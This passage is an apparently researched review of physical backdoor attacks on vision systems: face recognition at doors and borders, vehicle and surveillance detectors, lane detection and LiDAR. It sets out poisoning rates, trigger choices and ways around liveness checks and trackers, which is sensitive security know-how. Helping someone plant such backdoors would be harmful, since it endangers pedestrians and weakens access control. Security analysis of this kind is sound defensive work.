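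Real video frames are not independent. At 60 frames per second, somebody walking at normal speed moves about 2 cm between frames, so the light, angle and distance barely change. If glare on the sunglasses makes the trigger fail in one frame, it will probably do the same in the next. The umbrella study shows this kind of clustering. In the video that the researchers examined more closely, the failures came when the umbrella was near the edge of the range of positions that counted as the trigger, and an umbrella stays near that edge for many frames at a time.

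In the extreme case, all the frames succeed or fail together, and the chance of success is 70% under every rule in the table. Compared with independent frames, the attacker does worse when one success is enough (70% instead of near certainty) and better when five frames have to agree (70% instead of 17%). Real systems will fall between these two cases. An intruder at a door can make his tries more independent by stepping closer or tilting his head.

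None of these studies reports how often a person who walks up to a working system ends up with the wrong label. This per-encounter rate would be more useful than a per-frame rate, and measuring it would require different people to walk up to the system on many separate occasions.

### Firing by accident

A model can also learn too broad a rule. If all the poisoned photographs show one bandana and none of the clean ones shows anything similar, "cloth around the head" fits the training data as well as "this bandana", so training can't ensure that the model learns the rule the attacker intended.

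Wenger and colleagues tested whether other objects set off the backdoor by photographing volunteers in 26 other common accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery. With the bandana backdoor, more than half of the accessories set off the target label over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were among the worst. With the sunglasses backdoor, accessories set off the target label 20% of the time on average. Some of that 20% may be due to chance rather than the backdoor, especially with masks, which hide features the model uses.

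The researchers also tested 15 other pairs of sunglasses on the sunglasses backdoor, and only one pair ever set it off. This result was surprisingly good for the attacker, but it depended on who was in the clean data. Three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses, so the model had learned that glasses alone do not indicate the target. When the researchers removed those three people and trained new models, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time, and the average rate for the 26 accessories rose above 50%.

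A real staff database would nearly always include people with glasses, so the first result is the more realistic of the two for sunglasses. It would probably include far fewer in hats or headbands, because identity photographs usually show a bare head. A bandana backdoor in such a system might therefore fire for anyone wearing a woolly hat.

A busy camera shows how low the rate of accidental activation has to be. Suppose that 2,000 people pass it each day and 5% of them wear sunglasses, and that a fraction $f$ of those wearers set off the backdoor. The expected number of accidental activations per day is

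$$2000 \times 0.05 \times f = 100f$$

If every pair of sunglasses triggers the backdoor, as in the models trained without the glasses wearers, there are 100 unintended activations a day. If one pair in 15 triggers it, and does so every time, there are about seven a day. At $f$ = 0.1%, there is one every ten days. For a 90% chance of a month without any, $f$ would have to be below about 1 in 28,000, and an attacker could not show that the rate is that low by testing ten volunteers.

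Every activation also identifies the person as the same employee. If a system reports that employee seven times a day, each time with a different face in the picture, its owner has a good clue that something is wrong. The errors would recur with the same few people, since people tend to pass the same camera in the same sunglasses. But at the door of a small office, where perhaps two people a day arrive in sunglasses, the backdoor could easily go unnoticed for months.

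How often the backdoor fires by accident also depends on how many frames the system requires before it acts. In the umbrella study, the detectors reacted wrongly in 0.5 to 3.9% of frames on average when somebody held the umbrella in another position, and in 11% of frames in the worst video. Acting on any one of ten frames helps the attacker most, but if each frame independently has a 4% chance of a wrong reaction, the system would react wrongly 34% of the time, which could expose the attacker. A system that requires six of ten frames would almost never react wrongly.

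Those low rates cover only umbrellas in the wrong position. A stranger who walks past with an umbrella overhead meets the trigger condition, and the backdoor also worked in tests with a second person and a second umbrella. *CIS-BA* presents this as a strength of the attack. But on a rainy day, it would make the detector mislabel or miss many pedestrians, which anyone checking the system could hardly overlook.

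### Common objects and rare ones

Sunglasses and umbrellas attract no attention, but other people in a crowd will have them too and could activate the backdoor by accident. A rarer object, such as a facial tattoo in a particular design, avoids this but is easier for witnesses to remember.

An attacker can reduce accidental activations by training the model to tell the trigger from similar objects. When Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of volunteers in five other bandanas to the training data, accidental activations fell a great deal, though not to zero. However, this method requires the attacker to get more pictures into the training data and guess in advance which similar objects people will wear.

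Another option is to use a common object in an uncommon state. *FlowHijack* (2026), a study of models that control robots from camera images and instructions, uses an upside-down cup as the trigger. In simulated tasks, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time when the cup was between half and twice its original size, and 21% of the time at a hundredth of that size. Upright cups are meant to leave the backdoor dormant. That seems reasonable for most rooms, but not for a kitchen, where clean cups often stand upside down to dry.

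A trigger that stays in place can affect unintended victims even if nothing else resembles it. *FIGhost* (2025), which proposes fluorescent ink as a trigger for traffic signs, points out that ordinary physical triggers affect every system that encounters them, and that someone has to go back to remove them. An attacker who uses sunglasses as a trigger can take them off after getting through the door, but a sticker on a stop sign works on every passing car whose model has the backdoor. The attacker therefore can't single out one victim, and each further failure makes it more likely that someone will inspect the sign.

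The measures that make a trigger reliable may also make it less specific. A model that has learned to respond to a pair of glasses at any angle, size and brightness can use fewer details to distinguish that pair from others. Xue and colleagues did not test their models on people wearing similar accessories, so it is unknown how many accidental activations PTB adds.

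## Do the results carry over to face recognition at doors, border gates and in watchlist searches?

Nearly all the face experiments described so far used a model that picks one name from a fixed list. Deployed face recognition systems usually work differently, which changes what an attacker has to poison and what the backdoor has to do.

### From the camera to the decision

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, studied whole systems with these stages:

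1. Detection. A neural network finds the face in the picture and marks points on it, such as the eyes.
2. Alignment. Software turns and crops the face so that the eyes always sit in the same place.
3. Liveness check. Another network estimates whether the camera is looking at a living person or at a printed photograph or a screen.
4. Extraction. A third network, the feature extractor, converts the face into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding.
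5. Matching. The system compares the embedding with stored embeddings of people who have enrolled.

Two faces match if their embeddings are similar enough:

$$\frac{u \cdot e}{\|u\|\,\|e\|} \ge \delta$$

Here $u$ is the embedding of the face at the camera, $e$ is a stored embedding and $\delta$ is the threshold. The left-hand side is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more staff.

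*From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which compares a face with one person's stored pictures, from identification, which compares it with those of everyone in a database. A border gate that checks travellers against their passport photographs uses verification. A watchlist search uses identification, and an office door can use either.

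Enrolling a new employee means taking a picture and storing its embedding. This doesn't retrain the extractor, and the people in its training data are normally strangers to the organisation, so poisoned pictures of staff aren't used to train it. An attacker who slips a picture of himself into an employee's file may get enrolled under that name, but this is enrolment fraud, not a backdoor. To plant a backdoor, he needs access to the training data of the extractor or one of the other networks.

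The experiments with volunteers still apply to an organisation that fine-tunes a classifier on its own staff photographs. Some papers claim wider relevance. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* warns about passport, visa and surveillance systems, but its networks classified each face as one of a fixed list of people in YouTube videos, and the accessories were added to the pictures digitally.

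Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, tested the fixed-list attacks on systems that must recognise people absent from the training data, and the attacks performed poorly. The researchers got backdoors to work by designing a special loss function, which an attacker who can only contribute pictures cannot impose. Le Roux and colleagues later got backdoors to work by poisoning the data alone, though only for a fairly specific kind of impersonation.

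### Letting an impostor in

The backdoor has to move the impostor's embedding close to one that the system has stored. Whoever poisons an extractor usually can't know who will enrol later, so Le Roux and colleagues gave the attacker an insider accomplice who enrols while wearing the trigger. The poisoned examples teach the extractor to produce nearly the same embedding for every face with the trigger, so anybody who wears it afterwards matches the insider.

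With mislabelled poisoned examples, this attack matched close to 100% of pairs on all five extractor designs. The main tests used an injection rate of 5%. The researchers tried lower rates on one extractor, and a patch in the corner of the face still worked more than 99% of the time at 0.05%, which would be 500 pictures in a training set of a million. The attack failed at 0.01%.

Without an accomplice, the trigger has to match people who enrolled normally. Le Roux and colleagues never got this above 15.2%, and the highest rates came from the models that had learned their proper task least well. Geometry explains much of the difficulty. Suppose that $k$ enrolled people have embeddings at right angles to one another, which is roughly what happens when an extractor separates people well. The squares of the impostor's similarities to them can't add up to more than 1, so if he reaches the threshold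 with all of them,

$$k\,\delta^2 \le 1, \qquad k \le \frac{1}{\delta^2}$$

At a threshold of 0.3, one face can match at most 11 people, and at 0.5 only four. These numbers are a rough guide, because real embeddings are not exactly at right angles. They still suggest that no face can match everyone if the extractor is good.

An intruder needs to match only one person if the door system searches the whole staff list. Even a 1% chance of matching each person would give him a 63% chance of matching at least one of 100, if the chances were independent. At a border gate, he has to match the photograph in the passport he is carrying.

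*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a more successful "master key" attack by Guo and colleagues, which let one person pass for any enrolled user more than 90% of the time when 1% of the training data was poisoned. Their network classified whether two pictures showed the same person. It could probably learn to report a match whenever the attacker's face appeared, whereas a fixed formula for comparing embeddings can't learn such an exception. The attacker also designed and trained the whole network.

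### Hiding a wanted person

Making a wanted person match nobody should be easier. The backdoor only has to move his embedding away from the one on the watchlist, in almost any direction, and he needs no accomplice. A trigger that gives every wearer the same embedding would probably also hide him, because the police photograph shows him without the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues left this kind of attack out of their study, so the size of the effect is unknown.

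Some evidence comes from an attack that needs no trigger object. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes changes to a finished model's parameters that stop it from matching pictures of a chosen person, with little effect on anyone else. The same method can make the model match two chosen people to each other, and for one pair it did so in 91.5% of comparisons. The chosen person's own face triggers the error, so that person doesn't have to remember to wear anything. But the attacker needs to be able to alter the model and has to decide in advance whom to hide.

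Matching nobody helps an attacker only in a watchlist search. A failed match keeps him outside at a door and sends him to an officer at a border gate.

### A backdoor in a whole system

A trigger that fools the extractor may never reach it, because the detector could miss the face or the liveness check could reject it. Le Roux and colleagues measured this with 15 attacks on 20 combinations of networks, planting a backdoor in one network at a time. They multiplied the shares of faces that passed each stage to get a "survival rate":

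$$\text{survival} = \text{detected} \times \text{accepted as live} \times \text{matched}$$

For comparison, they included an attack from *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) that does not tamper with training. An insider enrols while wearing a mask with a computed pattern. The pattern makes an unmodified extractor give similar embeddings to everyone who wears the mask.

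The table shows results for one combination of networks. In every row, the insider and the attacker have the same trigger.

| Backdoored network | Trigger | Detected | Accepted as live | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Extractor | Faint wave pattern over the whole face | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Liveness check | Small patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
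| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Detector | Small patch | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| None | Computed mask | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

The detector attack's backdoor puts the marked points in the wrong places, so the alignment step turns the face by the wrong amount and the extractor then confuses different people.

Le Roux and colleagues conclude that a single backdoored network is enough to compromise the whole system. This is true of their systems, but the highest figures in the table matter less for physical attacks, because the researchers added all these triggers digitally and a faint wave pattern over the whole face is hard to wear. For the patch, an untampered liveness check reduced a nearly perfect attack to one that worked a fifth of the time.

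The survival rate also includes the liveness check only once, but the insider must pass it at enrolment and the attacker must pass it later. If each has a 20.5% chance and the outcomes are independent, the patch works on the first try in only about 4% of cases, though both can try again unless somebody is watching.

The backdoor explains only part of the result for glasses. It got spoofed faces past the liveness check, but an untampered extractor matched 62.5% of the pairs, apparently because identical glasses over the eyes made different people look alike. An organisation that lets people enrol wearing dark glasses may therefore get false matches even if nobody has tampered with its models.

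Le Roux and colleagues also tried a physical trigger, a beige sticky note held in the hand. They poisoned the extractor by digitally adding 20 photographs of the note, taken from different angles, to faces, and tested the system on ten people over two days. The survival rate was about 70% when both pictures came from the same day and about 20% when they came from different days. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. Covering two sides of the note with a hand or drawing a large circle on it made the attack fail.

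The lower figure is more relevant because an insider would normally enrol days or months before the attacker arrives. It is still high enough for an attacker who can keep trying at an unattended door. But both figures are based on only ten people and two days.

None of these studies planted a backdoor in the training of a commercial product. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* comes closest, with tests on five commercial face authentication services and three connected devices, but its attack targets enrolment. It calls attacks that require manipulating the training data "far from feasible", because attackers often know little about the system and can't alter the data behind a pre-trained model. This reasoning doesn't rule out a backdoor planted by a dishonest supplier.

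### Shifting a stored face

Some systems do learn from their users. Because faces change with age, beards and glasses, the system may add embeddings of pictures from accepted logins to the user's template, the set of embeddings stored for that person. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) studies how an attacker could exploit this.

The attacker has one photograph of the victim and access to the camera, but can't alter the images it sends. He wears glasses with a computed colour pattern that makes his embedding resemble the victim's just enough for the system to accept it. The system adds this embedding to the victim's template, which shifts what it accepts slightly towards the attacker. He returns with a different pattern that disguises him less, and repeats this until the system accepts his bare face.

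The researchers simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims. Each victim's template started with ten pictures. They counted an attack as a success when the system accepted more than half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The table gives the range across three extractors, with old and new pictures weighted equally.

| How the system compares a new face with the template | After 1 added picture | After 3 | After 10 |
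|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of the stored pictures | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With the closest stored picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| With a learned boundary around them | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

Comparing a face with the closest stored picture is the riskiest rule, because a single added picture close to the attacker's face can be enough to let him in. The victim would probably not notice, since the system still accepted him almost as often as before.

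These figures assume that the attacker has a copy of the extractor. When he computed the patterns on a different one, success after ten attempts fell to about 15% on average, mostly because the system never accepted his glasses. The researchers also drew the glasses onto existing photographs, so no one wore a printed pair in front of a camera.

This attack changes one person's template, not the network, whereas a poisoned training set affects every system that uses the resulting model. The attacker needs no access to training, but he has to visit the camera several times and fool an untampered model each time. Afterwards his own face works without a trigger. The victim can probably undo the damage by enrolling again from scratch, but that would not remove a backdoor from an extractor.

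It is also easier to stop. Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, required a PIN or password before it updated a template, and Apple's Face ID switched to a passcode after five failed attempts. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the attacker's pictures all shifted the template in the same direction. A check for this caught more than 99% of attacks by the time the second picture was added, but it also wrongly flagged 5 to 8% of legitimate updates.

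### Guards, PINs and liveness checks

Supervised enrolment is a serious obstacle to the sticky-note attack, because the insider has to hold up the note while the system records his face. Sunglasses would look normal at the door but odd in an identity photograph. Software is less dependable than a human supervisor. In a preliminary test by Le Roux and colleagues, an automatic check of picture quality let through 90% of faces with the patch and 79% of those with the mask.

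A card or PIN would stop an intruder who happens to match some unknown employee. It does little against an attacker with an accomplice on the staff, who can hand over his card and PIN. The remaining safeguard is the record of entries. Each time the attacker enters, the system records the accomplice's name, which gives the accomplice a good reason to refuse.

Liveness checks in commercial products may stop more triggers than those in the study, because Le Roux and colleagues had little access to the industry's data and methods and used simple classifiers. But the check is itself a trained network, and when the researchers put a backdoor in it and tested it separately, both designs accepted every spoofed face with the glasses trigger. An attacker could then hold up a printed photograph of an employee with the trigger added, without needing an accomplice. The survival rates don't show how often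 such a photograph would match the employee's normal enrolment picture. A guard would see the photograph being held up, so this is mainly a risk at unattended doors.

In a watchlist search, these safeguards protect against false matches but not missed ones. An officer who compares the pictures can dismiss a false match before anyone is arrested. But if a backdoor hides a wanted person, the system raises no alert, so the officer has nothing to check.

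## Does it work on the detectors used in vehicles and surveillance cameras?

The software behind a door camera processes one face at close range. A camera on a car or above a car park captures a whole scene, and an object detector has to find every person, vehicle and sign in it before the system can react to them. This gives a backdoor more kinds of error to exploit, since it could make the detector miss a pedestrian entirely as well as assign the wrong class.

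### What a backdoor can change

For each image, a detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence score. It first generates far more boxes than there are objects. Most designs then discard the boxes with low scores and, where several overlap on one object, keep only the one with the highest score. The final list can be empty, whereas a classifier has to give every image a label.

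Training has to cover all of this at once. For the YOLO detectors in *CIS-BA*, a widely used family, the loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{box}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{object}}$$

A detector's training loss has three parts, which penalize wrong classes, misplaced boxes, and errors about whether an object is present. An attacker can tamper with the boxes and classes that annotators assign to training images. If he relabels people who have the trigger as stop signs, the class part of the loss trains the detector to make the same mistake. If he deletes their boxes, the part for object presence trains it to treat such people as background. He can also add boxes where there is nothing, so that the detector later detects objects that aren't there.

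*TransCAB* (2022), which used a T-shirt as the trigger, found that hiding a person is harder than changing the person's class. Hiding was also harder in the umbrella experiments in *CIS-BA*. When the researchers attacked the person and the umbrella together, they changed both classes in 99.99% of frames and hid both in 95.4%. A likely reason is that the detector proposes several boxes for each object, and hiding fails if any one of them survives.

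Clean accuracy also needs a different measure. A reported box $B$ counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the true box $T$ enough, usually by at least 0.5 on this scale:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area}(B \cap T)}{\text{area}(B \cup T)}$$

Mean average precision (mAP) combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the detector reports, averaged over all classes. Good detectors score around 70 on the public collection used below, so a score of 68 doesn't mean that a third of the answers are wrong. The attacker needs the backdoor to leave the score roughly unchanged.

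### T-shirts and umbrellas

According to *CIS-BA*, Ma and colleagues were the first to show, in 2022, that a physical trigger can work on a detector. Their trigger was a T-shirt that made the detector stop reporting the person wearing it. They poisoned the training data with many real photographs, then added more from situations where the attack had done badly. The attack worked at up to about ten metres.

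The later T-shirt studies give an idea of the labour involved. *TransCAB* has a dataset of about 11,350 video frames of people and the shirt. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) added hats, bringing the total to about 11,800 images, and describes building such a dataset as time- and labor-intensive. An attacker would need fewer images, since some of these were for testing, but would still have to film the object in varied conditions and get the footage into someone else's training data.

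The umbrella attack avoids that work because the attacker changes only annotations, not the pictures themselves. In this case, the attacker changed the annotations of 1,779 images, out of 118,287, that already showed a person under an umbrella. An outside firm that annotates images for a carmaker would have this much access. The researchers trained the detectors with default settings, starting from the publisher's pre-trained models. In the six videos that varied light, angle and distance (up to 17 metres), the attack succeeded in at least 95.7% of frames. In three more, filmed at 5.5 metres while the umbrella's position relative to the person kept changing, it succeeded in 91.9 to 99.4% of frames. The largest drop in mAP on clean images was from 68.9 to 68.0.

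With this method, the attacker can only use combinations of objects that already appear in the data. The attack became reliable once more than 0.9% of the images were altered. Umbrellas are fairly common in MS-COCO, the collection used here, but driving footage from a dry region might not contain enough of them, in which case the attacker would have to look for another pair of objects.

The success rate for hiding counts every frame in which the backdoored detector missed the person, including any in which an untampered detector would also have missed them. This probably matters little at three metres, but at 17 metres, with an umbrella covering the person's head, such misses could account for part of the result.

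### A mug pasted into pictures

*DETOUR* assumes a much more powerful attacker, who trains the whole detector and publishes it for others to download. The researchers photographed a mug from several angles and pasted it into training images at random sizes and positions. They altered 30% of the training images in attacks that change an object's class and 70% in attacks that hide objects.

The researchers tested the backdoor by pasting the mug into other images, at 144 positions in each. Averaged over positions, the attack succeeded 79 to 83% of the time at changing an object's class, 91 to 99% at hiding objects, and 97 to nearly 100% at making the detector report nonexistent objects. Mean average precision (mAP) stayed between 70 and 72, compared with 72 for a clean model, except in one version that made the detector report nonexistent objects of random classes, where it fell to 64.

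These figures all come from edited images. The test for attacks that change classes was also easy, since an image counted as a success if the detector misclassified at least one object in it. A street scene with ten cars would count even if the detector classified nine of them correctly.

Size is a bigger problem for use on a road. In most tests the pasted mug was 50 pixels wide in an image 640 pixels wide. With a lens that covers 60°, a real mug 10 cm wide would have to be about a metre from the camera to look that big:

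$$\frac{0.1\ \text{m}}{2d\tan 30^\circ} = \frac{50}{640}, \qquad d \approx 1.1\ \text{m}$$

At 20 metres the mug would be less than three pixels wide. Preliminary tests in *DETOUR* suggest that triggers become much less effective as they shrink. A detector trained with a 50-pixel patch gave the target label 87% of the time at that size, but less than 10% of the time when the patch shrank to 10 pixels, as it would if it were five times further away. *DETOUR* varies the trigger's size in training for this reason, but no training can restore detail that the camera did not record. A mug could plausibly work on a robot at a table, but an attack on a car would need something much larger.

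### Road signs filmed from moving cars

*On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors in the Physical World* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether poisoning with edited images works in real scenes. The researchers placed trigger objects in real surroundings and filmed traffic signs and vehicles from moving cars and drones. The usual method, pasting a trigger into training images, works on classifiers but did not produce effective attacks on detectors in these videos.

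This seems to conflict with the example of the stop sign with the yellow note, in which Gu and colleagues trained an object detector on pasted squares and a real Post-it still worked. Both results can be true, though, because a single photograph taken for the purpose is an easier test than video from a moving car. *BadDet+* (2026), a later attack on detectors, also treats the poor performance of artificial triggers in the physical world as a problem to solve.

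Wenger and colleagues had found that pasted-in objects could replace real photographs in face recognition. The difference is probably due to scale. Their software cropped each face to fill the frame, so the sunglasses always took up a large part of the image. In a road scene, a sign may be 30 pixels wide and its trigger five pixels wide, and both change size constantly as the car approaches.

Doan and colleagues then designed a poisoning method for detectors, called MORPHING, and report that it was "remarkably successful" with real objects. In their published demonstrations, detectors read stop, give-way and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and a car as a motorcycle. In others, the same signs go undetected. These demonstrations are closer to what a car's camera records than the experiments with phones and volunteers, but selected clips can't show how often the attack fails. The negative finding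 about pasted triggers is more solid, and it means that success rates on edited images, such as those for the mug, are weak evidence of how well an attack would work on roads.

Attackers can narrow the gap by making the edited training images more realistic. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) imitates distance by scaling the trigger to the object it appears on, and trains the detector on deliberately difficult versions of the poisoned images. The second step requires the attacker to control training.

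### Lane markings

Driver assistance systems also use models that trace the edges of the lane as a set of lines, which a backdoor can bend, move or remove. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han et al., 2022) describes the first physical attack of this kind, carried out by poisoning the training set. The researchers report that it worked on large datasets and on physical vehicles.

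Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* that existing attacks had limited effect when the viewpoint, weather and light changed as they do on a drive. They replaced the fixed trigger with shapeless patches of mud or dirt, on the road or on the lens, and reported success rates about 25% higher on average.

A mud trigger can work even when the spots change shape, but only because the backdoor responds to spots of many forms, so ordinary mud from a wet farm road can also set it off. A fleet with this backdoor would make lane errors whenever its cameras got dirty, although engineers might well blame the dirt. Traffic cones can also set off a backdoor by accident, because they stand beside lane markings at roadworks.

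*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports the clearest real-world figure, a 57% success rate against a backdoored version of LaneATT, a published lane detector. The researchers put two kinds of cone on the road at four closed sites and tested the attack on 100 pictures taken by day and by night. With a sample of 100, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 47 to 67%, and pictures from the same site are not fully independent.

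This success rate was lower than in their simulations, which they expected because the model had not been trained on pictures from the test sites. An attacker would face the same difficulty. They did not test the cones in real rain, but used software to add rain, blur or obstructions to the pictures. The success rate then fell to between 45 and 49%. In the worst case, about a fifth of the successful attacks stopped working, a drop they call slight.

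Even a small lane error can be dangerous. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If it follows a line that is wrong by 2.4°, it reaches the edge of the lane in 20 metres, or about 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h. But the error would have to persist for most of that time. If the lane detector gets every other frame right, the software can average the lines over several frames and make the steering error much smaller.

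### Laser scanners and thermal cameras

Many automated vehicles also carry LiDAR, a scanner that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. It produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, each with a brightness that depends on the surface. A detector finds the objects in the cloud and puts a three-dimensional box around each one. An image trigger such as a printed pattern does not affect the LiDAR data unless it changes the shape or reflections of the object.

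An earlier LiDAR backdoor used a large ball on a car's roof as the trigger. *MOBA*, a 2026 conference paper by Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, describes a trigger designed to be less conspicuous. It is a coated metal plate, 8 by 12 inches, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign and placed in the rear window. The glass returns few laser points, so a bright patch there stands out in the LiDAR data. The materials cost less than ten dollars.

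The coating matters because a shiny surface sends the pulse back to the scanner only when it faces it squarely, whereas a rough white one scatters light in all directions. Distance works against the attacker here too. The scanner's beams spread out, so the number of points that land on a plate of width $w$ and height $h$ at distance $d$ falls with the square of the distance:

$$n \approx \frac{s\,w}{d} \times \frac{s\,h}{d} = \frac{s^2 w h}{d^2}$$

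Here $s$ depends on how closely the scanner spaces its beams. The plate returns a quarter as many points at twice the distance. The researchers simulated both effects when they added the plate to training scans from KITTI, a public driving dataset. They assume the attacker can alter a small part of such a dataset, including its labels, but cannot access the training process or the model.

The researchers then tested the real plate on a parked car, making about 500 paired camera and laser recordings at various distances and angles. In the main version of the attack, the detector still detects the car but draws far too small a box around it. The table shows the reduction in box size for the new method and for earlier attacks that they adapted to the same sign.

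| Detector | Input | Reduction, new method | Reduction, earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | Laser | 94% | 43–50% |
| SECOND | Laser | 94% | 34–40% |
| PointPillars | Laser | 90% | 40–46% |
| MVX-Net | Laser and camera | 96% | 63% |

The paper defines these attack success rates by how much the boxes shrink, so 94% doesn't mean that the attack worked in 94 out of 100 recordings. The figure for hiding the car is the share of boxes that disappeared, which was 95% on VoxelNet.

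Ordinary signs might activate the backdoor by accident. In a comparison of materials, paper versions of the sign still gave 46 to 51%, more than the 37% for bare aluminium. Some of this may be the effect of any sign in the window rather than the backdoor. But if ordinary plastic signs act like the paper ones, the detector would misjudge the size of many family cars, and someone comparing its boxes with the camera pictures would notice.

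Thermal cameras also seem vulnerable. *Physical Backdoor* (Yin et al., 2024) used an object's temperature as the trigger and tested the attack at a traffic intersection and in a parking lot. The highest success rate was 98.38%.

### From a wrong detection to a collision

In these experiments, an attack succeeds if the detector's output is wrong. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on what the rest of the vehicle does with that output, and the three kinds of error have quite different consequences.

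Misclassifying an obstacle often matters little. A car that mistakes another car for a motorcycle will still avoid hitting it, and one that mistakes a pedestrian for a stop sign may well brake. For signs, only the class matters, so reading "stop" as "110 km/h" is serious. Detecting an object that isn't there can cause sudden braking and perhaps a rear-end collision. The most dangerous case is failing to detect a pedestrian, if the failure lasts long enough.

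How long is long enough depends on the car's stopping distance. With speed $v$, a delay $t$ before the brakes act and deceleration $a$, it is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a delay of half a second and hard braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 9 metres from 30 km/h. To cause a collision at 50 km/h, the backdoor has to hide the pedestrian while the car is more than 21 metres away. The longest distance in the umbrella videos was 17 metres, so they cover the stopping distance in a slow street or a car park, but not at 50 km/h.

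Suppose the detector would normally first detect the pedestrian at 40 metres. At 50 km/h, the car has 1.4 seconds, or 14 frames at ten frames a second, before it is too late to stop. Cars usually don't brake for a single detection, because detectors sometimes report things that aren't there. Tracking software links detections from frame to frame and typically accepts an object only after several in a row. The table shows the chance that the tracking software accepts the pedestrian in time for the car to stop, assuming that detections in different frames are independent.

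| Frames in which the backdoor hides the pedestrian | Car reacts to any one detection | Car needs three detections in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 44% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 99% | 22% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 65% |

Requiring several frames to agree, a rule meant to prevent false alarms, makes it harder for an intruder to get a door system to recognise him as somebody else, but easier for an attacker to hide a pedestrian. Even a backdoor that works in only 70% of frames would hide the pedestrian more than three times out of four from the cautious tracker, which needs three detections in a row. In practice, the trigger tends to fail for several frames at a time, so three detections in a row would be more likely than the table suggests.

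Tracking helps if the car has already seen the person. The software normally keeps tracking an object for a short time after losing sight of it, and estimates where it has moved, in case something is blocking the view. The car would therefore not immediately lose track of someone who opens an umbrella after tracking has started.

A second sensor can also catch the error, but only if the backdoor hasn't affected how the system uses it. MVX-Net in the table above combines camera pictures with laser scans. Chaturvedi and colleagues left the camera pictures in its training data untouched, but the attack still worked because a single network had learned from the false labels how to combine the two sensors' data, and to disregard what the camera showed. A radar with its own software that wasn't trained on those labels would still detect something ahead. Likewise, automatic emergency braking can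 prevent the collision if it relies on separate measurements, but not if it takes its list of objects from the backdoored detector.

Maps are useful against attacks on signs. If the map shows a stop sign or a 50 km/h limit where the detector reports a 110 km/h limit, there is good reason to doubt the detector. Maps don't help against attacks involving pedestrians, other cars or temporary signs at roadworks.

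Models that turn camera images directly into driving or robot commands allow fewer such checks. The robot controller in *FlowHijack*, which responded to an upside-down cup in simulation, is one example. It outputs a movement, with no list of objects to compare against tracker or radar data. A separate system could still stop the machine before it hits something.

A missed detection can lead to harm more directly with a surveillance camera than with a vehicle. In a yard with an alarm that goes off when a detector finds a person at night, the camera is often the only sensor, and there are no vehicle dynamics to consider. An intruder who takes 20 seconds to cross the view appears in 200 frames at ten frames a second. If the T-shirt has a 99% chance of hiding him in each frame, independently of the others, there is an 87% chance that the system detects him at least once, but almost no chance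 that it detects him in three consecutive frames. The camera still records him, so a guard watching the screen, or the police afterwards, would see him.

The studies with the most detailed measurements provide little direct evidence of how a backdoor would affect a production vehicle. Chaturvedi and colleagues recorded what the detectors reported about a car, and *CIS-BA* used phone footage of people. No vehicle braked or steered in response to the detectors' output in either study. Both used published research models trained on public data, as did *DETOUR*, and none of the three tested a production vehicle. Such a test is harder to arrange for a backdoor than for an evasion attack, which anyone can try by buying a car and holding a printed patch in front of its camera. A backdoor has to be in the car's model beforehand, so researchers would need the manufacturer's help or a way to replace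 the software.

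## How many poisoned examples are needed, and must their labels be false?

An attacker who doesn't train the model has to get poisoned examples into somebody else's training data. Each one takes work and gives the owner another chance to notice. Wenger and colleagues report that their physical triggers required poisoning 15 to 25% of the training data, a share few outsiders could control, while Chen and colleagues needed to poison only about 0.01%.

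### Share or number?

Much of this gap comes from the size of the training set. Wenger and colleagues used 428 clean photographs, so adding 76 poisoned ones makes the set 15% poisoned, and adding 143 makes it 25%. The table gives both the percentage and the number of poisoned examples for several attacks described earlier. The studies used different tasks and tests, so the success rates are only roughly comparable.

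| Attack | Trigger in the training pictures | Poisoned examples | Injection rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues, faces (VGG16) | Six real objects, without the earrings | about 143 | 25% | 98–100% |
| Wenger and colleagues, everyday objects | Real sticker | about 50 | 5% | about 90% |
| *CIS-BA*, object detectors | Umbrellas already in the pictures | 1,779 | 1.5% | 96–100% |
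| Xue and colleagues, faces | Real accessories | about 50 | 0.5% | up to 100% |
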